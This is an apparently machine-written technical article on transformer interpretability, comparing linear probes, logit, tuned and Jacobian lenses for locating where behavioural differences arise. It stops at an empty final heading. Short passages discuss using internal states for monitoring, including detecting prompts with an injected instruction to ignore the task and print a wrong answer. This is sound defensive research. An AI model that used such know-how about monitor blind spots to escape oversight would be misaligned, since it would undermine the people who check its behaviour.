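# Where behavioural differences arise in a transformer: intermediate representation or late readout

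## What would it mean for a difference to arise in the representation or in the readout?

When Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model from Meta, is asked how many times the word "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times, it answers 10 if commas separate the words and 14 if only spaces do. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, could recover the correct count from the model's internal activity even with only spaces between the words.

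Llama and nearly all other current language models are transformers. In a transformer, a stack of layers revises a set of internal vectors computed from the text, and a final step turns one of these vectors into a prediction of the next word. When one model behaves differently under two prompts, or two models behave differently under the same prompt, the middle of the network may already hold different content, or it may hold the same content that the end of the network turns into a different answer. Telling these cases apart is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. The question has to be restated before an experiment can answer it.

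### From tokens to an answer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each. Every layer then adds its output to these vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each position the residual stream.

A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the product back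 to the stream. Modern models also normalise the vector before it enters each part, to control its size.

Because layers only ever add, the last state at a position equals any earlier state plus everything that came afterwards:

$$h_L = h_k + \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} F_l \qquad\qquad \text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$$

Here $h_k$ is the residual stream after layer $k$, $L$ is the number of layers and $F_l$ is what layer $l$ adds. $F_l$ also depends on the streams at earlier positions, since attention reads from them. After a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which is the dot product of the token's row in $W_U$ with the normalised vector. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) uses the same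 split at layer $k$ to decode a prediction from the middle of the network.

If the model is choosing between 10 and 14, the relevant quantity is the logit margin, $(w_{10}-w_{14})\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$, where $w_{10}$ and $w_{14}$ are the two rows of the unembedding. The additive structure lets us split this margin into the contributions of single heads and MLPs, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows for logits in general. The split is exact only if we treat the normalising scale as a constant, although it depends on all of $h_L$.

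### The two accounts

If the miscounting arises in the representation, the variable that the answer depends on already differs between the two conditions in the intermediate layers. With spaces between the words, those layers would contain a count of 14, or no usable count. If the miscounting arises in the readout, this variable is the same in both conditions, and later layers use it differently.

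Both kinds of failure occur, at least in tiny models. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes models with so few possible inputs that all of them can be checked. In one variant, the right answer was weakly present inside the model for part of training and then faded, and the trained model guessed among shapes almost at random. In another, a simple decoder recovered the answer nearly perfectly at every checkpoint, but the trained model read the wrong slot in up to 87% of the cases that could show which slot it read.

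The usual decoder is a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to recover a variable from a layer's activations. For each layer, they record the vectors for many inputs whose label they know, fit a weighted sum of each vector's entries to the label, and test it on inputs left out of the fitting. Venkatesh, for instance, used 13 prompts with three to fifteen repeated words and fitted one regression per layer to the vector at the last position, leaving out one prompt at a time. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses* that the researcher chooses the labels in advance, so the result may not reflect how the model itself works. In lists of identical words, the count also rises in step with the length of the prompt, so a probe that recovers only the length would score just as well.

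"Readout" also has several meanings. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, use it to mean only the unembedding matrix. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, include the final normalisation. Their measurements also give some support to using the word for the last few layers as a whole, because in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, roughly the last fifth of the network writes the winning token into a form that lines up with the unembedding. The broadest meaning is any later use of a representation, which would include an attention head halfway through the network that reads from the wrong place.

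Whether a failure belongs to the readout can depend on which of these one means. *RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark for video-language models that count repeated actions, compares a linear probe with the model's own answer. Both start from the same final state, and the probe does better. *RepProbe* argues that the unembedding is also a linear map of that state, with at least as much capacity as the probe, so the representation is sound and the fault must lie in the output pathway. This seems too quick if the output pathway is only the unembedding. The probe's direction is fitted to the labels, while the unembedding has one fixed row for "7" that must serve every context in which a 7 might come up. One could equally say that the late layers failed to align the count with those rows.

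From here on, "readout" means the late layers, the final normalisation and the unembedding together. The architecture has no fixed point where the late layers begin, so any claim that a difference arises in the representation or in the readout is relative to some layer $k$.

### Why the whole state can never be the same

Within one model, the readout cannot differ between two prompts. The weights are fixed, so everything after layer $k$ is a single function from the residual streams at all positions to the logits, and identical streams produce identical logits. If the comma prompt and the space prompt lead to different answers, then after every layer $k$ their residual streams must differ at some position.

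The argument requires the two runs to match at all positions after layer $k$. If they matched only at the last position, they could still diverge, because attention in later layers can bring in different information from earlier positions. A study that compares only last-position vectors therefore omits part of the readout's input.

In practice, different prompts produce different states even when the model gives them the same answer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for almost all parameter settings, two different prompts produce different final states at the last token. Because the network's components are smooth, the squared distance between the two final states is an analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single setting that separates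 the two prompts rules out the first possibility, and ordinary gradient descent does not push the parameters into the measure-zero set. Billions of comparisons on six models turned up no collisions. The theorem does not cover deliberately non-smooth operations such as quantisation, which rounds the numbers, and it allows the distance between two states to be tiny. Where it applies, though, two different prompts do not literally have "the same representation".

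A readout-stage account of one model has to specify which variable it is about. Suppose the state after layer $k$ carries a count $c$ and, separately, information $s$ about the format of the list, and write the later layers as $G(c, s)$. On this account, $c$ is equal in the two runs, $s$ differs, and $G$ gives a different answer because of $s$. If this is right, carrying $s$ over from one run to the other will change the answer, and carrying over $c$ will not. The account is also compatible with a representation-stage account of the format, since the same experiment can show that the count is the same in both runs and the format information is not. Much of the apparent disagreement about where an error is located would go away if people said which variable they meant.

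Identifying which variable a probe has decoded takes work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines models that reason in writing before they answer, and distinguishes the answer a model is about to mention from the answer it will finally give. The next mention becomes readable from layer 20, while the final answer stays below the detection threshold at every layer. Someone who probed for "the answer" without this distinction could easily mistake the next mention for the final answer.

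### When the weights differ

Between two models the argument no longer applies, because each has its own function after layer $k$. He and colleagues show the simplest case, with two checkpoints from a single training run. A token's logit is $h \cdot w$, the final hidden state times the token's row in the unembedding, and so its change from one checkpoint to the other has three terms:

$$\Delta \ell = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

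The first comes from the state and the second from the unembedding. The third needs both to change, and it belongs to neither side.

Their example is the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" in Pythia-1B, a research model with public checkpoints. For a hidden state from an early checkpoint, that checkpoint's unembedding scores the wrong verb, "is", above the right one, "are", while the finished model's unembedding scores "are" higher for the same state. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a probe recovered whether the subject was singular or plural almost perfectly by training step 512, when the model's accuracy in choosing the verb form was still at chance. The output lags behind the representation mostly early in training, and He and colleagues find that the gap later closes on several tasks.

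When matrices are swapped between models, the result can depend on how the models' coordinates happen to line up. On a set of agreement sentences, the final unembedding raised the accuracy of early Pythia-1B states from 0.800 to 0.925. After He and colleagues rotated it to match the early unembedding as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566, so the gain depended on the original alignment. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that read from or write to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Two separately trained models may therefore store the same thing in different directions, so comparing their vectors directly means little.

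Models with a common ancestor are easier to compare. Belrose and colleagues trained layer-by-layer decoders on LLaMA 13B and applied them to Vicuna 13B, an existing chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. These decoders, combined with Vicuna's own unembedding, did nearly as well as decoders trained on Vicuna itself, so fine-tuning had mostly preserved the coordinates that matter for prediction.

### Trigger, decodability and writing

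The question of where a difference arises can have several correct answers, even within one forward pass. One answer is the trigger, the feature of the input or of an early state that sets the difference off. Another is the layer where a probe can first tell the two conditions apart or recover the relevant variable. A third is the component that writes the difference into the output by adding a vector that moves the logit margin. In the counting case, the delimiter triggers the error from upstream, the count is decodable from the early layers, and an MLP near the end writes the wrong number. Venkatesh also found two wordings of the instruction for which the same leading digit entered that MLP, but only one produced the error. We should expect such cases under the fixed-function argument, because two states can agree on the leading digit and differ in much else.

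A probe can decode information that the model is not using. Elhage and colleagues observe that whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless another layer deletes it, so a probe may find a variable at layer 30 only because layer 5 wrote it and no later layer removed it.

*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) compares the information that can be read from a model's states with the information the model uses, testing four open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 2,256 factual questions. Rana averaged the states of all the questions to which a model gave the same answer, then measured how often a new question's state was closest to the average for its own answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The other models showed a similar jump within a single layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. Rana then took questions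 the model had got wrong and shifted their states from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. At 90% of the network's depth, it corrected 83% to 97%, while random shifts of the same length corrected 2% to 4%.

The early failures are the most informative result because states before the jump already carried some information about the answer, well above what chance or the spelling of the question would give, yet pushing them in that direction did no more than a random push. Rana suggests that the answer may reach the last position only at the jump and overwrite what was there, but he did not test this. The late successes call for some caution because those shifts are almost half the length of the state and could simply insert the answer.

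### What depends on the answer

The two accounts call for different repairs. Venkatesh argues that if the model has lost the count, the remedy is better training or a better architecture, but if it has the count and fails to express it, one should look for the component that intercepts it. For factual errors, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that setting the model's support for the right answer is enough to correct most failures in most of the models it covers. But being able to decode a variable does not guarantee that changing it will change behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in Gemma for whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, but steering along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the risks the model then took.

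The distinction also matters for monitoring. If a difference arises in the representation, a probe in the middle layers can detect it before the model answers. If it arises in the readout, a probe for the count will give the right number in both conditions, so it will provide no warning. Similarly, He and colleagues point out that a probe alone would overestimate what a model can express early in training.

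Rana's results are more encouraging, but only for measures that require knowing the right answer, which a monitor in use would not have. Some wrong answers were near misses, where the model picked the right option once it saw a list. The state at the layer of the jump separated these from real gaps in knowledge about as well as the final output did, with scores of 0.75 to 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's confidence in its reply, which can be computed without the right answer, scored between 0.49 and 0.66.

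The full state at a middle layer determines the logits, so a monitor trained on the errors rather than the count could in principle flag the space-separated list in advance. But it might well do so by detecting the format, in which case it would miss the same error when something else caused it.

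## How can a prediction be read from an intermediate layer?

Another way to decode a model's middle layers is to apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to them, a method called the logit lens. Unlike a linear probe, it needs no labels, and every state in the residual stream is the right size for it. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) applied it to the middle layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and often got legible words.

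### The logit lens

To read layer $k$ at one position, we treat the residual stream after that layer as if it were the last state:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_k) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_k)$$

Repeating this at every layer gives a curve for each candidate token. The model computes its actual output from $h_k + \sum_{l>k} F_l$ rather than from $h_k$ alone, so the lens shows which token would score highest if all later layers added nothing.

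The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors with 1,600 entries and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. When nostalgebraist ran it on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. A fairly good guess formed in the middle layers, and later layers refined it. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, some layers predicted "enormous" or "massive". After "aut", some predicted the ending of "autoreceptor" before the prediction changed to "autoregressive". The final prediction was usually among the middle layers' top candidates, even when they ranked a different token first.

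One example did not follow this pattern. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have kept enough information to copy the word, but in a form the lens could not decode. nostalgebraist warned more generally that the lens shows only some of what the activations contain.

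The logit lens would return gibberish on a model that had exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotated its vectors differently at every layer. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why trained models tend not to do this. Each layer adds to a running total, so the coordinates stay the same unless training pushes them to change. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers from Pythia-6.9B and found that only deleting the first seriously damaged its predictions, which fits this explanation. However, the logit lens is much more drastic, because it deletes all the later layers at once.

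### An example with two candidate tokens

Suppose a model has a residual stream with only three entries and is predicting either "10" or "14" as the count for a space-separated list. The unembedding row for "10" is $(1, 0, 0)$ and the row for "14" is $(0, 1, 0)$. We can ignore the normalisation because it would scale both logits by the same factor.

After layer $k$ the state is $(2, 1, 3)$. The logit lens gives "10" a score of 2 and "14" a score of 1, so the logit margin is $+1$. If these are the only candidates, "10" has a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.73$. The later layers then add $(0, 3, 0)$, so the final state is $(2, 4, 3)$. The margin is now $-2$, the probability of "10" is about 0.12, and the model answers "14".

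The third entry records that spaces separate the words. Both unembedding rows have a zero in that position, so the lens would give the same margin whatever the entry's value. A later layer may still use the entry to add 3 to the score for "14". The lens correctly shows that the state at layer $k$ favours "10", but not that the state also contains information that would change the answer to "14".

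### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to fix two faults of the logit lens. The first is that the logit lens arbitrarily replaces the later layers' outputs with zero. If those outputs are far from zero on average, the rest of the model may depend on that average as a constant, and without it the unembedding receives a vector unlike any it received in training. The tuned lens corrects this by adding a learned vector $b_k$.

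The other fault is that a feature may lie in different directions at different depths. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the states at each pair of layers, which describes how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The covariances grew less alike the further apart the layers were, and often changed sharply at the last one. Layer 4 also introduced two entries with enormous variance that dominated everything else. If layer $k$ stores its support for "10" in a direction that only later layers turn towards the row for "10", the logit lens will miss it. A learned matrix $A_k$ can make that turn in advance:

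$$\text{TunedLens}_k(h_k) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_k h_k + b_k)$$

A matrix combined with an added constant is an affine map, and each layer has its own. The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts $A_k$ and $b_k$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q_k$, averaged over many positions in ordinary text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_k) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_k(v)}$$

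The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows when the lens gives little probability to a token that the model favours. The lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether right or wrong, so training does not reward it for learning facts that the model has not learned. Probes trained on true labels can learn such facts, which is a known problem. Training starts from the identity map, which is the logit lens, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

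### How the two lenses performed

The experiments in that paper date from 2023 and cover models with up to 20 billion parameters. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, whereas the tuned lens did. On BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In 2021, nostalgebraist had already noticed that the logit lens worked poorly on GPT-Neo and tried keeping the last layer in the decoder, which helped only partly.

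Even where the logit lens gives sensible words, it can systematically favour some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, using first the lens and then the model's final layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, a token's probability can appear to rise in the last layers merely because the lens underestimated its probability in earlier ones. The tuned lens had a far smaller bias.

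The tuned lens also predicted text better than the logit lens, with lower perplexity at every layer across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token, and a model that always guesses evenly among 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20. The tuned lens's perplexity curves also differed less from model to model. A map trained for one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers too. In Pythia-12B, the more similar the covariances of the two layers were, the less a transferred map's predictions worsened, with a rank correlation of $-0.78$. We would expect this if the maps are correcting for a gradual change of coordinates.

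A lens could also predict the output well by using features that correlate with it but that the model does not use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output the most. They then removed the same directions from the model's states, setting each to its average value, and ran the later layers. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

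Another experiment, in Pythia-160M, tested whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. It took the ten directions in a state that most influence the lens's output and replaced the state's components along them with those from another text. The resulting changes in the two outputs were more alike at later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

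These tests are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on features that influence the model. But they average over ordinary text, and they do not show that the token the lens ranks first at layer 18 is a step in computing the answer.

### Hiding an intermediate answer

The tuned lens is a poor choice for some questions because it is trained to match the final output. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, investigated whether Llama-2 passes through English when it handles other languages. They gave it four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word such as "fleur", and chose target words that were single tokens in both Chinese and English.

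Under the logit lens, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the network. The probability of the English "flower" then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word overtook it and rose steeply over the last five layers. Versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all showed this pattern. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. The tuned lens learns to map intermediate states to the final prediction, which here is Chinese, so it would likely turn an English-like state into a Chinese word.

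For instance, suppose the third entry in the counting example is 3 for space-separated lists and 0 for comma-separated ones, and the later layers add 3 to the score for "14" only when there are spaces. A tuned lens can then reproduce the final output exactly by adding the third entry to the second. For a space-separated list, it gives "14" at layer $k$ with a margin of $-2$, although the entries for the two answers still favour "10" there. The curve therefore doesn't show the intermediate answer "10", which later layers override, so the change appears to happen earlier than it does.

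Wendler and colleagues concluded that the logit lens finds English words in the middle layers because those layers hold a concept that lies closer to its English name, not because the model first produces an English word and then translates it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they measured how closely the states aligned with the rows of the unembedding. Up to layer 70, the alignment was only about 20% as strong as for a typical token's own row, and it rose to 30% as the Chinese word replaced the English one. Most of each middle-layer state thus lay in directions that contribute little to any token's score.

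Later work found that this detour depends on the model. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Gemma-2-27b went through English the most, and the more multilingual Aya-23-35B did so less. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had models convert words from one non-Latin script into another. They found pieces of the word in Latin letters in the upper layers, before the target script appeared. The tokenizer also affects what the lens can show. They illustrated the result with the old Llama-2-13B because newer tokenizers split the Hindi script into bytes, which the lens shows as unreadable fragments.

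In some studies the choice of lens makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can stand in for closed ones, replaced its logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 held-out prompts. The change had no significant effect on its layer-by-layer results, though the study trained the tuned lens with only one random seed.

### The Jacobian lens

A newer method estimates what the later layers do to a state instead of fitting a map to the final prediction. It comes from a team at Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If we nudge the state at layer $k$ a little, the final state changes too, and for small nudges the change is proportional. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions, with one number for the effect of each entry at layer $k$ on each entry at the end. Gurnee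 and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens and used the result in place of all the later layers:

$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{k,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t} \qquad\qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_k) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_k h_k)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. If $J_k$ is the identity matrix, the method is the logit lens. Averaging over many texts is meant to capture what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than how the model uses it in one particular prompt. The average includes later positions, so a word can also rank high when the model is likely to use it several tokens from now. The result is therefore not strictly a prediction of the next token.

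The difference from the tuned lens is that between cause and correlation. In the counting example, there are two ways in which the later layers might come to add 3 to the score for "14". They might read the third entry of this state, or an attention head might fetch the same information about spaces from an earlier position and leave the third entry unused. If the later layers work in the same way on all texts, the three lenses give these margins at layer $k$:

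| Method | Later layers read the third entry | Later layers read an earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | +1 | +1 |
| Tuned lens | −2 | −2 |
| Jacobian lens | −2 | +1 |
| Model's final output | −2 | −2 |

The tuned lens cannot distinguish the two cases, because the third entry predicts the answer equally well in both. The Jacobian lens can, because slightly changing an unused entry does not affect the output. But the left-hand column shows that the Jacobian lens may miss an intermediate answer if the later layers override it in the same way on most texts. Of the three lenses, only the logit lens leaves out the later layers entirely.

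Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question required identifying Mars as a step towards the answer, "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments of words before 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onwards, with "Mars" lower at some layers.

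They also assembled six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. The Jacobian lens recovered this concept most often on all six, and the tuned lens did worse overall than the logit lens. On two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. When they instead scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. These results directly support the worry of Wendler and colleagues, who had based it only on how the tuned lens is trained.

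The comparison also showed that, in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix $A_k$ was close to the identity and its advantage in predicting the output came from the constant $b_k$. This constant is the same for every input, so two prompts could give similar tuned-lens curves in those layers even if they have little in common.

The Jacobian lens also did better in interventions. Each lens assigns a direction in the residual stream to each token. On prompts that needed several steps of reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the model's states. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. In models of three sizes, swapping one concept for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also switched the model to the corresponding answer more often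 than swapping along the other lenses' directions.

The method can only label concepts that are single tokens, and it works only in a middle band of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, puts this band at roughly 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The words are noise before this band and converge on the model's upcoming output after it. All three lenses agree in the last few layers, so the choice among them matters most for conclusions about the middle of the network.

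The inventors of the method made this comparison on their employer's models. But they have published their code, and other groups now use the lens on open models. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, applied it to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The study counted an entity as present if one of the entity's words was among the top 100 tokens of the whole vocabulary, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control entity.

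*U-Space* (2026) describes one variant, the R-Lens of Blank and colleagues, which changes how the derivatives are computed so that errors build up less and results in earlier layers are cleaner. Another variant, in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately for each, and combines the eight matrices with weights that can be negative.

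The plain logit lens is still used because it takes almost no compute, and controls can account for some of its bias. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes sound as input, in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* Across ten clips, the concept behind the right answer appeared in 1% to 34% of the middle-layer readings, while unrelated words such as "banana" appeared in 0.12%. They also found many Chinese words, although the clips and questions were in English, and checked that these were not just tokens that the lens ranks highly on any input. The Chinese word for "music" ranked first on 30% of the music clips and on 6% of the others.

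### Lenses and linear probes

All these lenses end in the unembedding, so they show only content in directions that they map to token logits, whereas a linear probe can detect a variable in any direction. In the counting example, a probe would recover the list format perfectly from the third entry, but the logit lens would show no trace of it because that entry has no direct effect on either logit. The entry influences the answer only if a later layer uses it.

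Most of a concept's representation may be detectable by a probe but have little effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues took the average state of Claude Sonnet 4.5 when someone asks about a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the difference into a combination of a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the first part with that of another item brought the other item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. A probe trained to recognise the concept could score very well by using the remainder, even though the remainder hardly affects what the model says in this test.

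A variable can be present in a model even when a lens does not show it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top tokens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model used the grammatical property in both cases, but only the second question put its name in a form the lens could detect. Likewise, if a model has miscounted and a lens does not show "10" in its middle layers, the count may still be there.

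A monitor can also use intermediate states without translating them into words. Belrose and colleagues used tuned-lens curves to detect prompts with an added instruction to ignore the task and print a wrong answer. The curves separated these prompts from normal ones perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a simple measure of how far a middle-layer state lies from states from normal prompts did as well or better on eight of the nine.

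As with a probe, decoding something with a lens does not show that later layers use it. Gurgurov and colleagues combined probes and a lens with an intervention. Their probes on the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B distinguished text in its native script from text in Latin letters almost without error. To find out what controls the script of the output, they copied the activity of individual attention heads from a run on Hindi in its native script into a run on Hindi in Latin letters. Copying five heads only for the first token switched the output to the native script in 36% of cases, and copying them throughout switched it every time.

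## What can make a difference appear at the wrong layer?

Researchers usually apply a probe or a lens at every layer and assume a difference arises at the layer where the curves for the two conditions separate. This estimate can be too late or too early for several unrelated reasons, and controlling for one often doesn't control for the others.

### Differences that the unembedding does not read

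Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, whose rows in the unembedding are $w_A$ and $w_B$. Apart from normalisation, the logit margin depends only on the part of the state that lies along $w_A - w_B$. Let $a$ be a direction of length 1 at right angles to this vector, and let two prompts produce these states after layer 10:

$$h_1 = m + a \qquad\qquad h_2 = m - a$$

The vector $m$ is the part the two states share, and it is also at right angles to $a$. Since $(w_A - w_B)\cdot a = 0$, both states have the margin $(w_A - w_B)\cdot m$. They also have the same length, so normalisation does not separate them. But a linear probe that reads the coordinate along $a$ gets $+1$ for one prompt and $-1$ for the other, so it tells the prompts apart perfectly.

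If layer 30 reads this coordinate, multiplies it by 3 and adds the result to a margin that was 0, the margin becomes $+3$ for one prompt and $-3$ for the other, and the model gives opposite answers. The logit lens shows two identical curves up to layer 29 and a sudden split at layer 30. Someone who saw only these curves would place the difference in the readout, although the variable that the answer depends on has differed since layer 10. Many directions can carry a difference that the curves don't show. If the vectors have 4,096 entries, the directions at right angles to $w_A - w_B$ span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions.

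In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind when Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers. They tried to decode each digit of the sum from the state that produces it. Linear probes were near chance up to layer 23 and more than 80% accurate from about layer 24, while the logit lens recovered little until layer 30 of 36. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also reports that, in Gemma-2-9B, a probe can typically decode the answer to an analogy at an earlier layer than the logit lens can.

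*Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), on video-language models, interprets such a gap as information present but not yet aligned with the choice of an answer. One can check the alignment by measuring the angle between the probe's direction and the rows of the unembedding. But almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, so a small cosine means little without a comparison. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) provides such a comparison for counting. Its count probes aligned with the output rows no better than chance, while a probe for the token the model was about to produce aligned 3.3 times as strongly.

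Directions that barely affect the unembedding's output can still affect behaviour, because later layers use them. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, ranked the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to them and took the weakest 5%. They gave Qwen3-8B passages containing a fact that contradicts common knowledge. The model normally preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases, but this fell to 22% when they shuffled the weak components between token positions in layers 20 to 23. It fell only to 81% when they instead shuffled components to which the unembedding responds moderately, chosen to do the same general damage to the model's predictions. The weak directions mattered little for questions without a passage, so the damage was fairly specific to using the context. In Llama-3.1-8B the rate fell less, from 83%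 to 65%.

The obvious control is to run a probe alongside the lens. A tuned lens can also help, depending on how flexible its map is. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a tuned lens that can only rescale and shift each entry of the vector, to keep it from learning the task. If $a$ is a single entry where both rows are zero, this restricted lens will miss the difference entirely, just as the logit lens does.

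### Small differences between similar states

Comparing whole states instead of decoding them has its own problem. Take the states $(10, 0.1)$ and $(10, -0.1)$. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is

$$\frac{10\cdot 10 - 0.1\cdot 0.1}{10^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{99.99}{100.01} \approx 0.9998$$

If the later layers multiply the second coordinate by 50 and write the result into the margin, the first state gets a margin of $+5$ and the second state gets $-5$. With only two candidates, the probability of A is 0.993 in one run and 0.007 in the other. In a plot of cosine similarity by layer, the two runs would appear to be the same until the late layers separated them.

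Real models also give different outputs from very similar states. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) fed English words to Llama-2-7B in two forms, as the usual single token and as an artificial split, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They compared the two states in the second-to-last layer and the model's next-token predictions. In the fifth of splits with the most similar states (mean cosine 0.97), the top prediction differed from that for the intact word in 22% of cases. In the least similar fifth (mean cosine 0.65), it differed in 76%. Similarity is therefore a good guide on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular pair of states will give the same prediction.

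There are also reasons to expect the decisive feature to be small. Lampinen (2025), in *Representation biases*, argues that networks represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones, even when the computation needs both. This biases two common methods towards simple features: principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, and representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of distances between states. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) makes the same point about methods that reconstruct activations, since reconstructing whatever varies most reduces their error most.

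A low similarity score can also mislead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function even though their linear CKA tends to zero. CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It depends on how strongly each feature is scaled and on whether a network stores a feature more than once, neither of which has to change the output.

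*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that as its own measure of similarity approaches 1, so does the probability that two representations support a task about equally well. But this result describes a limit, and how close to 1 the similarity must be depends on how much the later layers amplify the remaining difference. It is more useful to compare the distance between the two conditions, along a direction that the later layers use, with the distance between prompts within one condition. In the example above, a gap of 0.2 in the second coordinate is large if prompts in the same condition differ by only 0.01.

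### Shared directions and vector length

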